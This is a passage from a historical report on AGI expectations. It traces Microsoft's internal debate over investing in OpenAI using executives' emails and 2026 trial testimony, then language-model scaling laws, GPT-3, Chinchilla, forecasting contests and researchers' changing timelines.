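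Nadella asked several executives how he should reply. Brett Tanzer, who managed the OpenAI account, told them that OpenAI was using up its three-year computing allowance in half the time. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, wrote that the new deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently another way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. A few days later he put the likely loss at about $150 million and called the deal a "non-starter".

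Zander thought publicity from Altman and Musk would help Azure, and he was willing to treat a modest loss on OpenAI as a marketing expense. But the Dota project was awkward for Microsoft to advertise because its purpose was to beat human players. Microsoft's public relations staff had understood from Nadella's earlier guidance that the company didn't want to promote "machines beating humans".

Altman then made a cheaper offer. OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox games division and share its technology and intellectual property in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team liked the idea but wouldn't pay for the extra $35 million to $50 million of computing that OpenAI wanted.

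This second refusal is better evidence of Microsoft's low expectations. Altman originally asked mainly for cheap computers, and even someone who expected AGI soon could have declined to rent them out at a loss. The Xbox offer included OpenAI's technology at a fraction of the cost, and Tanzer still had trouble finding anyone at Microsoft to sponsor it.

### The emails of January 2018

On January 10, 2018, Nadella raised the question again. "I can't tell what research they are doing," he wrote in a message that Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes. He also didn't see how the research would help Microsoft get ahead. He had heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of "big AGI breakthroughs". Nadella didn't endorse this claim, but he thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or other partners.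 He complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing from it.

Musk was a poor source for the rumor. That same month, he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. He could have believed both if he thought AGI was close and Google would get there first. But Microsoft's executives were hearing only the encouraging rumor, not his warning about OpenAI.

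Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". He thought Altman's interest in beating human champions might come from wanting to match DeepMind. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and didn't know what Microsoft would get for its money. He thought OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning graphics chips it could have rented from anyone.

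Eric Horvitz, another senior Microsoft scientist, had tried to interest OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman in a different kind of project, in which AI would extend people's abilities rather than beat them. Brockman was friendly but not very interested. Horvitz suspected that OpenAI had chosen Dota to show that AI could "crush humans", because Musk wanted people to worry about AI.

These emails are strong evidence of the executives' views in early 2018, because the executives were writing privately and discussing AGI directly. But Scott and Shum denied only that a breakthrough was imminent. Neither gave a date, so either could have expected AGI in fifteen years or in a hundred. The executives were also arguing over whether to spend a lot of money, which gave opponents of the spending a reason to stress their doubts.

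Scott worried that if Microsoft said no, OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure on the way out. He said OpenAI was recruiting well and quickly gaining credibility with AI researchers. He wanted its goodwill, but wasn't sure that alone was worth the price. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon, bad-mouth Microsoft, and then produce "some big new innovation" that Amazon would share. So Zander thought OpenAI might invent something valuable, which is a much weaker belief than expecting AGI.

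Microsoft turned the deal down, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google instead of Amazon. In April 2019 OpenAI's five-player program beat the reigning world champions, again with restrictions on the game.

### Scott changes his mind

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A few weeks later, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI planned a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Scott was still wary of OpenAI, but now he was worried about its finances and structure. He replied to his colleagues on March 7 that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan, and that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

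Late that year, Scott had dinner with Altman in Menlo Park. He testified in 2026 that Altman told him OpenAI was setting up a company under the nonprofit that would cap how much investors could earn. According to GeekWire, Scott also learned that his friend Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a Microsoft board member, was investing in it. Hoffman was the donor Scott said he'd had in mind in March. Microsoft still hadn't decided to invest.

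On June 12, 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates his reasons for wanting a deal. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's AI researchers while they competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt".

He changed his mind after those laboratories took the computing systems they had built for games and used them for language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Microsoft couldn't easily copy the results. Google had published the design of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but Microsoft's engineers needed about six months to train their own version because their computing systems weren't good enough. Scott estimated that Google had gained a year to put BERT into products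 and start on larger models.

Customers were already benefiting from Google's lead. Scott wrote that Google Search had improved by 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". Microsoft had strong researchers, but its core deep learning teams were very small, and he thought it was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gaps between the two companies.

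Scott's account also explains why the Dota project had not persuaded him. He and his colleagues had seen little use for a program that played games. They gave less thought to the data centers and software that OpenAI and its rivals had to build to train such programs, and this infrastructure turned out to be useful for language as well.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained "why I want us to do this". The Justice Department's antitrust case against Google made the exchange public in 2024, so Musk's lawyers didn't choose it, but the judge let Microsoft black out the most sensitive passages. According to the article *Email Microsoft didn't want seen reveals rushed decision to invest in OpenAI*, these included nearly everything Scott wrote about OpenAI. The visible text is about Google's lead, but Scott may have discussed OpenAI's chances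 of building AGI in the part Microsoft hid.

### Gates objects, and Microsoft invests

Gates opposed the investment. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should develop AI in-house instead of betting so much on OpenAI. A person could make that argument whether they thought AGI was near or far. Gates also doubted the technology. In *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath quotes an unpublished book that Nadella later co-wrote. Its account of a dinner in August 2022 says that Gates had long wanted a capable AI assistant but had been skeptical that language models were the way to build one.

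Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. He said this years after those models had succeeded, so he may have remembered being more confident than he was. But the 2019 email supports him on the main point, because Scott wrote in it that language models had changed his mind.

Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion that June. In their memo, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He thought building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted what he called a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer with such extreme demands that Microsoft would learn what kind of data centers it needed to build. Google's own laboratories already served this purpose.

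The companies announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud supplier and agreed to build it a supercomputer. Microsoft could receive at most $20 billion in profits, 20 times its investment. Hood thought this cap was hardly a sacrifice, since it was "larger than 90% of public companies". She told Nadella and Scott that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it computing power than from its share of the profits.

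Hood, Scott and Nadella therefore had good reasons to invest even if AGI was never built. They wanted to catch up with Google, improve Azure and sell more computing. AGI was much more prominent in the public announcement, where Altman said its creation "will be the most important technological development in human history". Nadella praised the same ambition, though he was unlikely to question a partner's goal while announcing the partnership.

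Scott wrote in June that the interesting thing about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's researchers was "the scale of their ambition", because it drove improvements in everything from chips to data centers. He could have valued those improvements without expecting the researchers to reach AGI.

### The rounds of 2021 and 2023

Within six months of the first investment, the companies had built a supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a much larger language model. Altman still needed more money. In October 2020 he told Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them with the fewest compromises.

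When the companies negotiated again in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Microsoft invested another $2 billion that March but didn't make the investment public until January 2023. In June 2021 Microsoft released its first product using OpenAI's technology, GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code.

Nadella was also becoming uneasy about how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to make a much larger investment, he emailed colleagues that he was afraid it would end up like IBM, with OpenAI in the role Microsoft had once played. In the early 1980s, IBM had hired Microsoft, then a small company, to supply the operating system for its personal computer. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers and became far more powerful in the industry than IBM. GeekWire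 reported Nadella's email after Musk's lawyer produced it in court.

The comparison shows how far Nadella's opinion had moved since 2018, when he couldn't tell what OpenAI's researchers were doing. Seven months before the release of ChatGPT, he thought their technology might become the most valuable part of the partnership. But the comparison doesn't show that he expected AGI. Operating systems made Microsoft rich without changing what computers could do in principle. Nadella was worried about losing control of an important product, and he would have been just as worried if he expected very useful software that fell well short of AGI.

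Microsoft wanted evidence that OpenAI could sell products. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that $100 million in revenue was the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022. According to her deposition, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott required this revenue before Microsoft would invest up to $10 billion more. The companies began negotiating that summer, before ChatGPT was released, so its success can't explain why the talks started, though it can only have helped the deal.

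The table shows the three main investments. The amounts and caps come from the judge's summary of the evidence in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The model rights for 2021 and 2023 come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath reproduces.

| Date | Investment | Most Microsoft could receive | Rights to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive right to sell one model for a year |
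| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | All of OpenAI's technology from before or during the agreement, except AGI |

Microsoft added $750 million in late 2024, and a restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps and left it with about 27% of OpenAI.

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes this as a target. It is also the sum of the three caps in the table, so it was the most Microsoft could receive under the starting terms. The figure doesn't show how likely anyone at the company thought that return was.

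Zitron, in *Why Did Microsoft Invest In OpenAI*, quotes a report by The Information that several top Microsoft executives told colleagues around this time that OpenAI's business would eventually fail, even if its technology was good. The claim comes from one unnamed former manager, so it deserves little weight. If it is true, some people at Microsoft admired OpenAI's technology and supported or tolerated the deal without expecting the company to prosper.

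### What the executives said on the stand

Nadella testified on May 11, 2026 that the decision to invest was a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. Microsoft's own researchers had to work with fewer chips. He said the company was leaving much of the most important development work to OpenAI and "taking a massive dependency" on it. This was close to what Gates had objected to in 2019.

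Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella described the partnership with OpenAI as a "win-win" in which Microsoft took on "all the risk", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. When Musk's lawyer asked about the $92 billion return, Nadella said it could just as easily have been zero.

That statement served a defendant's interests, and it left out that OpenAI had to buy its computing from Microsoft, so some of the money would come back as Azure revenue while OpenAI was still losing money. Hood had seen this advantage in 2019. But Nadella was right that the risk was large. Michael Wetter, who worked on the deals for Microsoft, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers and running costs, would pass $100 billion by mid-2026. He put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through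 March 2025.

Scott had to explain his 2018 email about the donors. He testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was even in a position to pursue the business it was proposing, and that he had worried the talks would be a distraction. He also said that both companies were behind Google at the time. His June 2019 email, written long before Musk sued, supports what he said about Microsoft's position. He also claimed that he was thinking of Hoffman, not Musk, when he wrote about the donors, but only his own testimony supports this.

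Microsoft's fear of its rivals is clearest in the testimony about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned five days later. Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and he confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion. That was about twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI as a whole. Nadella hadn't wanted to hire them, but he thought the worst outcome would be for them to "go to our competition".

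### AGI in the contracts

The licenses OpenAI granted Microsoft in 2021 and 2023 excluded AGI. Under terms that lasted until 2025, OpenAI's board could also cut Microsoft off from later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

A company that expected AGI within a few years would have been reluctant to pay $10 billion on those terms, since it would lose access just as the technology became most valuable. Nadella and Scott probably thought AGI was unlikely to arrive before Microsoft had earned its money back. But the exclusion was important to OpenAI, whose stated mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and Microsoft may have had to accept it to get a deal. Google's agreement to an AGI oversight board when it bought DeepMind is hard to interpret for the same reason.

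Microsoft later bargained to weaken the clause. Under the restructuring of October 2025, an independent panel had to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032 even if AGI was declared. The companies removed the clause in 2026. By then Microsoft's executives may have thought AGI was close enough to matter. They also had a commercial reason to want the clause changed, because the original version let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's access by deciding for itself what counted as AGI.

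## 2018 to 2022: language models improve with scale and some insiders change their minds

In June 2019, Kevin Scott told Microsoft's leaders that language models had changed his mind. The best models at the time could write a page of plausible prose but do little else. Within three years, researchers had made them more than a hundred times larger. The models could by then do simple arithmetic, unscramble words and solve some competition math problems, although nobody had written rules for any of these tasks. Some researchers concluded that reaching AGI mostly required building bigger networks. Others, including the head of AI at Facebook, saw the same trend but expected the money for bigger models to run out.

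### Learning from the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for billions of tokens.

This kind of training doesn't need the hand-labeled examples that Andrew Ng stressed in 2016, because the right answer at each point in ordinary text is the next word.

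In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen offers an explanation, shared by many enthusiasts, of why learning to guess words should teach a network anything else. Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who did not work at any of the laboratories, wrote the essay after GPT-3 came out and has revised it since. The essay follows a model as it learns to predict text one character at a time. At first the model guesses at random and needs 8 bits of information to identify each character. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that spaces come every few letters, it needs about 5. Learning to spell reduces this to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits its sentences start to make sense.

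People need about 0.7 bits per character, and the last part of the gap between models and people is the hardest to close. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things." A model that correctly predicts "she" does better than one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Other rare errors include treating someone in a story as alive after they have died, or having ice cream melt in a freezer. To avoid all such errors, a model would have to keep track of people, objects and causes. Branwen argued that a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to understand it.

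Branwen had long found this argument unconvincing and compared it to a magic trick. Even if perfect prediction requires intelligence, a network might never learn to predict perfectly. Training might take more text than exists, or the network might stop improving once it had learned grammar and a lot of facts. The only way to find out was to build large models.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had upvoted the links.

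GPT-2 could continue a news story or a piece of fiction for a page or more. On topics common in its training data, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. It could also translate and summarize a little without any training for those tasks, but much worse than specialized programs. On the Winograd test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with the previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. OpenAI expected more data and computing power to improve the results. It withheld the full model at first because it feared people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam.

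GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters and almost the same design as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) focused mainly on what it could learn from its prompt, the text that a user gives it. In the "few-shot" setting, the user types some examples of a task, usually between 10 and 100, and then a new case without an answer. For example, a prompt might list English phrases with their French translations and end with an untranslated English phrase, and the model continues the pattern by translating it. The model's parameters don't change, so it learns nothing permanently.

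With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition problem right and 94% of three-digit subtractions. It solved about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. To see whether it had memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

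They also tested GPT-3 on skills unlikely to appear in its training text. When they inserted random punctuation and spaces into words, GPT-3 recovered 67% of the words after seeing examples, compared with 8% from an instruction alone. On 374 analogy questions from the old SAT college entrance exam, it scored 65%, while the average applicant had scored 57%. About 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

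GPT-3 also failed in odd ways. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word. It did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence followed from another. Given a definition of the made-up verb "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other for several minutes and then went outside for ice cream.

GPT-3 clearly narrowed most of the gaps Ilya Sutskever had listed in 2016, though it still couldn't keep learning over time. Ng had complained that machines needed far more data than people did, and this was still true of GPT-3, which trained on about 300 billion tokens.

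Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), recalled that the paper met with "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a huge model for moderate gains on standard tests. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop about GPT-3 found it remarkable that the new abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size.

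### The scaling law

OpenAI had good reason to think GPT-3 would be better than GPT-2. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) had reported how a model's "loss" depends on its size. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text that the model hasn't seen.

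For models with plenty of data and training time, they found that

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary) and N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which means that it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. A model ten times larger would have a loss of about 2.5 and give the right token about 8%. Another tenfold increase would bring this to 12%.

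The gains are steady but require large increases in scale. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, has an even smaller exponent, about 0.05, so a company that used its compute as efficiently as possible would need about a million times more of it to halve the loss.

The regularity impressed people more than the size of the gains. Some of the trends held across a range of more than ten million to one, and the exact shape of the network hardly mattered. The formula let a laboratory estimate in advance the loss of a model a hundred times larger than any before it. Training such a model had previously been a gamble. Kaplan and colleagues had tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, still improved roughly as their formula implied.

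They also knew that the trend had to end, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their formulas began to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, estimates they thought could be off by a factor of ten either way. They had no solid theory of why the law held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats scaling laws as local fits to experiments, since the slope can change from one setting to another.

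### The Chinchilla correction

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan's team advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Most laboratories followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens.

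In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that the advice was wrong. The team trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text.

Part of the error came from the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Engineers normally lower it toward the end of training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models, regardless of the amount of text. When the team measured the loss partway through a long run, before the learning rate had fallen fully, it was higher than it would have been in a properly planned short run. This distorted the comparison between size and data. Most of the team's models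 were also very small.

DeepMind tested its result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a Microsoft and Nvidia model more than seven times its size on a wide range of tests. The table gives Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, and the ratio of text to size calculated from them.

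| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

This was mostly good news for people who believed in scaling, because laboratories could build much better models without spending more. But the laboratories would also need far more good text than they had planned for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run.

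### Why the loss doesn't give a date

Nobody could predict the date of AGI from these curves. The formulas relate loss to parameters, text and compute, but they don't show how quickly companies will buy more compute, which depends on budgets and chip supplies.

It was also hard to tell what a model with a given loss could do. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit subtractions right, while the full model got 94%. By Kaplan's formula, that increase in size lowers the loss by only about 18%. A researcher who knew both losses could not have worked out from them that one of the models would be able to subtract. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, which is fairly steady overall but can't be used to predict which technologies will come next.

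Gwern Branwen estimated that a model with up to a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut the loss by roughly another 30%. Branwen did not know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody else who did.

The scaling laws were good evidence that language models would keep getting better at prediction. To estimate when AGI would arrive, a forecaster also had to guess how low the loss would need to be, and whether a low enough loss would be sufficient at all. Even a model that predicted text as well as a person might fall short of AGI, because many jobs require someone to remember last month's work or to act in the world and deal with the results.

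### The scaling hypothesis and Anthropic

Some people were willing to make that guess. According to the scaling hypothesis, as Branwen defines it, intelligence comes from training simple networks with simple methods on varied data at a large enough scale. Once researchers had a design that scaled well, they wouldn't need to invent separate parts for reasoning or planning, because these would emerge as the network grew.

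Branwen came to this view slowly. In 2004 the hypothesis had seemed like numerology, and even in 2020 Branwen had expected the gains to start shrinking before models reached 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and the gains continued. "I was wrong and they were right," Branwen wrote about the hypothesis's early supporters.

In the essay, Branwen wrote that Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI believed in the hypothesis and that Google's researchers did not. In Branwen's account, Google Brain was too focused on products, while DeepMind thought AGI would require several separate inventions, each of which could then be scaled up. Branwen was an outsider relying on published work and arguments on Twitter, so the essay is weak evidence of what people at either laboratory privately thought.

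Branwen also thought, mistakenly, that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. By early 2022 Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia had all trained models of comparable or greater size. Better language models also improve search and translation, so a company could have reason to train one without accepting the scaling hypothesis.

Anthropic's founders took a larger personal risk. Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues went with him. They set up Anthropic in 2021. Four of its founders, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, were among the ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper, and six had helped write the GPT-3 paper. In May 2021 the company announced that it had raised $124 million to build more reliable and general AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had worried publicly about AI for years, led the investment.

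Amodei said in a 2023 interview that the group had shared two beliefs after working on GPT-2 and GPT-3. They thought models would keep improving almost without limit as they received more compute, and that scale alone would not make them safe. Amodei was recalling this as chief executive of a company that had profited from the first belief, but his colleagues' published work from 2020 supports his account. The company's founding is good evidence that they expected much more powerful systems, but the May 2021 announcement gave no date for AGI, and disagreements about safety and how to run OpenAI could have led them to leave even if they had thought AGI was decades away.

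### Pesenti and the cost of compute

In July 2019 Jerome Pesenti, who ran both AI research and applied AI at Facebook, spoke in San Francisco about the growth of computing costs. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019) reports that he cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute behind the most advanced systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. Pesenti agreed that more compute still brought gains, but he expected them to come more slowly, "because you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year."

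He went further in an interview with Wired that December, saying that the field would hit a wall because the largest experiments already cost seven figures and nobody could afford nine or ten.

Pesenti was right about the growth rate. By the estimates in Branwen's essay, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had announced two and a half years earlier. If compute had grown tenfold every year, GPT-3 would have taken several hundred times as much. But GPT-3 was still a large advance, so progress didn't depend on keeping up that pace. Pesenti also misjudged what companies would pay. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in the same month as his talk in San Francisco.

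Pesenti's objection to AGI was separate from his doubts about cost. "I don't believe in AGI," he told Fortune in an interview published in January 2020 (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*). "I think it is a bad term." He didn't think human intelligence was a single, general-purpose system, and he disliked the term's association with the singularity. He preferred narrower aims, such as software that could learn from less data or carry a skill from one task to another.

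Facebook as a whole had not necessarily rejected the goal. Yann LeCun had set up its research laboratory explicitly to create human-like intelligence, but by 2020 its managers were defending the laboratory's budget with other results, such as better translation and automatic detection of hate speech. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Kahn that he judged the laboratory by its effect on products, though he gave it more time than he would give a product team.

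Pesenti had left the company by December 2022. A Weights & Biases podcast episode from that month, *Jerome Pesenti* (2022), describes him as excited by the progress of language models but still skeptical of the term "AGI".

Other skeptics accepted that models would keep growing but doubted that it would matter much. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it. The post did identify a specific ability to watch, abstract reasoning, and a test of mathematical reasoning soon provided some evidence about it.

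### The MATH forecasts

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school math competitions. The problems usually take several steps, and a model gets credit only if its final answer is exactly right. When Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for existing models.

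In August 2021 the group paid for a forecasting contest on MATH and three other tests. It recruited professional forecasters, who earn more when their predictions are accurate, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. At the time, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high.

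Google announced its Minerva model on the day the first forecast came due, and it scored 50.3%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) shows that the forecasters had given such a high score a very low probability. Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, since he had found the forecasts too optimistic and was himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. He had no recorded predictions from other researchers to confirm this.

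In the forecasters' defense, the contest's website limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate prediction with no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of what that group expected for 2026. The timing of Google's announcement also made the miss look worse, since the forecasters would have come much closer if it had been a day later.

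Minerva differed from GPT-3 in its training data and methods as well as its size. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH. They trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics and had it write out its working before each answer, which raised the score to 33.6%. They reached 50.3% by having it try each problem many times and choosing its most common answer. Someone who had extrapolated from size alone would have made much the same mistake as the forecasters, because better data and methods could very quickly improve a model that was already large.

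The forecasters underestimated progress on a broad multiple-choice exam, where they expected 57% and the best model scored about 68%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition programs could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. The contest is therefore strong evidence that well-informed people had underestimated language models, but weaker evidence that they had underestimated AI in general. By 2025, even a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, had scored 85% on a sample of 500 MATH problems, according to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

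### Changing one's mind

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2009 that human-level AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he writes that he changed his mind "sometime during the pandemic", when he saw what the new models could do. In 2022 he took a temporary position at OpenAI to work on AI safety. He recalls that people confidently told him GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and ridiculed him for failing to see it. He was writing after the fact, but the post is about his own mistake, and Branwen's description of the scoffing supports his account.

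Peter Norvig, a longtime research director at Google and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied to the post. He wrote that he had been torn about Ray Kurzweil for a decade, because Kurzweil's methods seemed poor but his predictions had turned out better than Norvig's own. Over time, he had come to lean toward Kurzweil.

*Updating my AI timelines* (2022) records the forecaster Matthew Barnett's change of mind as it happened. Barnett had become known for his long timelines, and earlier that year he had offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. In December 2022 he moved his median to 2047 for AI that would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, a higher bar than AGI. He had realized that he was underestimating both the returns to scaling and the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion or more on training. Trying ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released days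 earlier, also helped convince him, though he attributed this to his own earlier ignorance of what such models could do rather than to a major new ability.

Another reason Barnett gave was that almost everyone else he knew was shortening their timelines too. He tried to allow for a bandwagon effect but still thought their agreement was a reason to shorten his own.

### The Lemoine affair

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Google had put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on paid leave. Lemoine had been testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for hateful or discriminatory language, and had come to believe that it was sentient. In April he had sent executives a document making his case, and two senior managers looked into his claim and dismissed it. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to congressional staff about Google's conduct and published his conversations with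 the chatbot. Google fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security rules.

The Lemoine affair is weak evidence that Google employees couldn't speak openly about powerful AI, though it is often taken as a sign of this. His claim was about sentience, which is a separate question from whether a system is capable enough to count as AGI. He had also given outsiders confidential material about an unreleased product, which most companies would treat as grounds for dismissal whatever the subject.

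Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the managers who dismissed Lemoine's claim, had just written in The Economist about his own conversations with LaMDA. He wrote that he felt the ground shift under his feet and increasingly felt that he was talking to something intelligent. Google did not discipline him for the article. Its spokesman acknowledged that some researchers were considering the long-term possibility of general AI, but said it made no sense to treat current chatbots as though they were people.

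A Google vice president could therefore say in a magazine that the company's chatbot was something like intelligent, and its press office could mention general AI as a distant possibility. Lemoine made a much stronger claim about a product that already existed, and took it outside the company. Colleagues with milder views may still have become more cautious after seeing many AI researchers mock him in public.

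## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public reversals of 2022 to early 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Some researchers had already shortened their timelines for human-level AI because of GPT-3 and its successors, but few people outside the industry had used a language model. Over the next fourteen months, two of the most respected scientists in deep learning publicly shortened their timelines too, and several large companies began to use the term AGI, or a similar one, for work they were already funding.

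### What was new about ChatGPT

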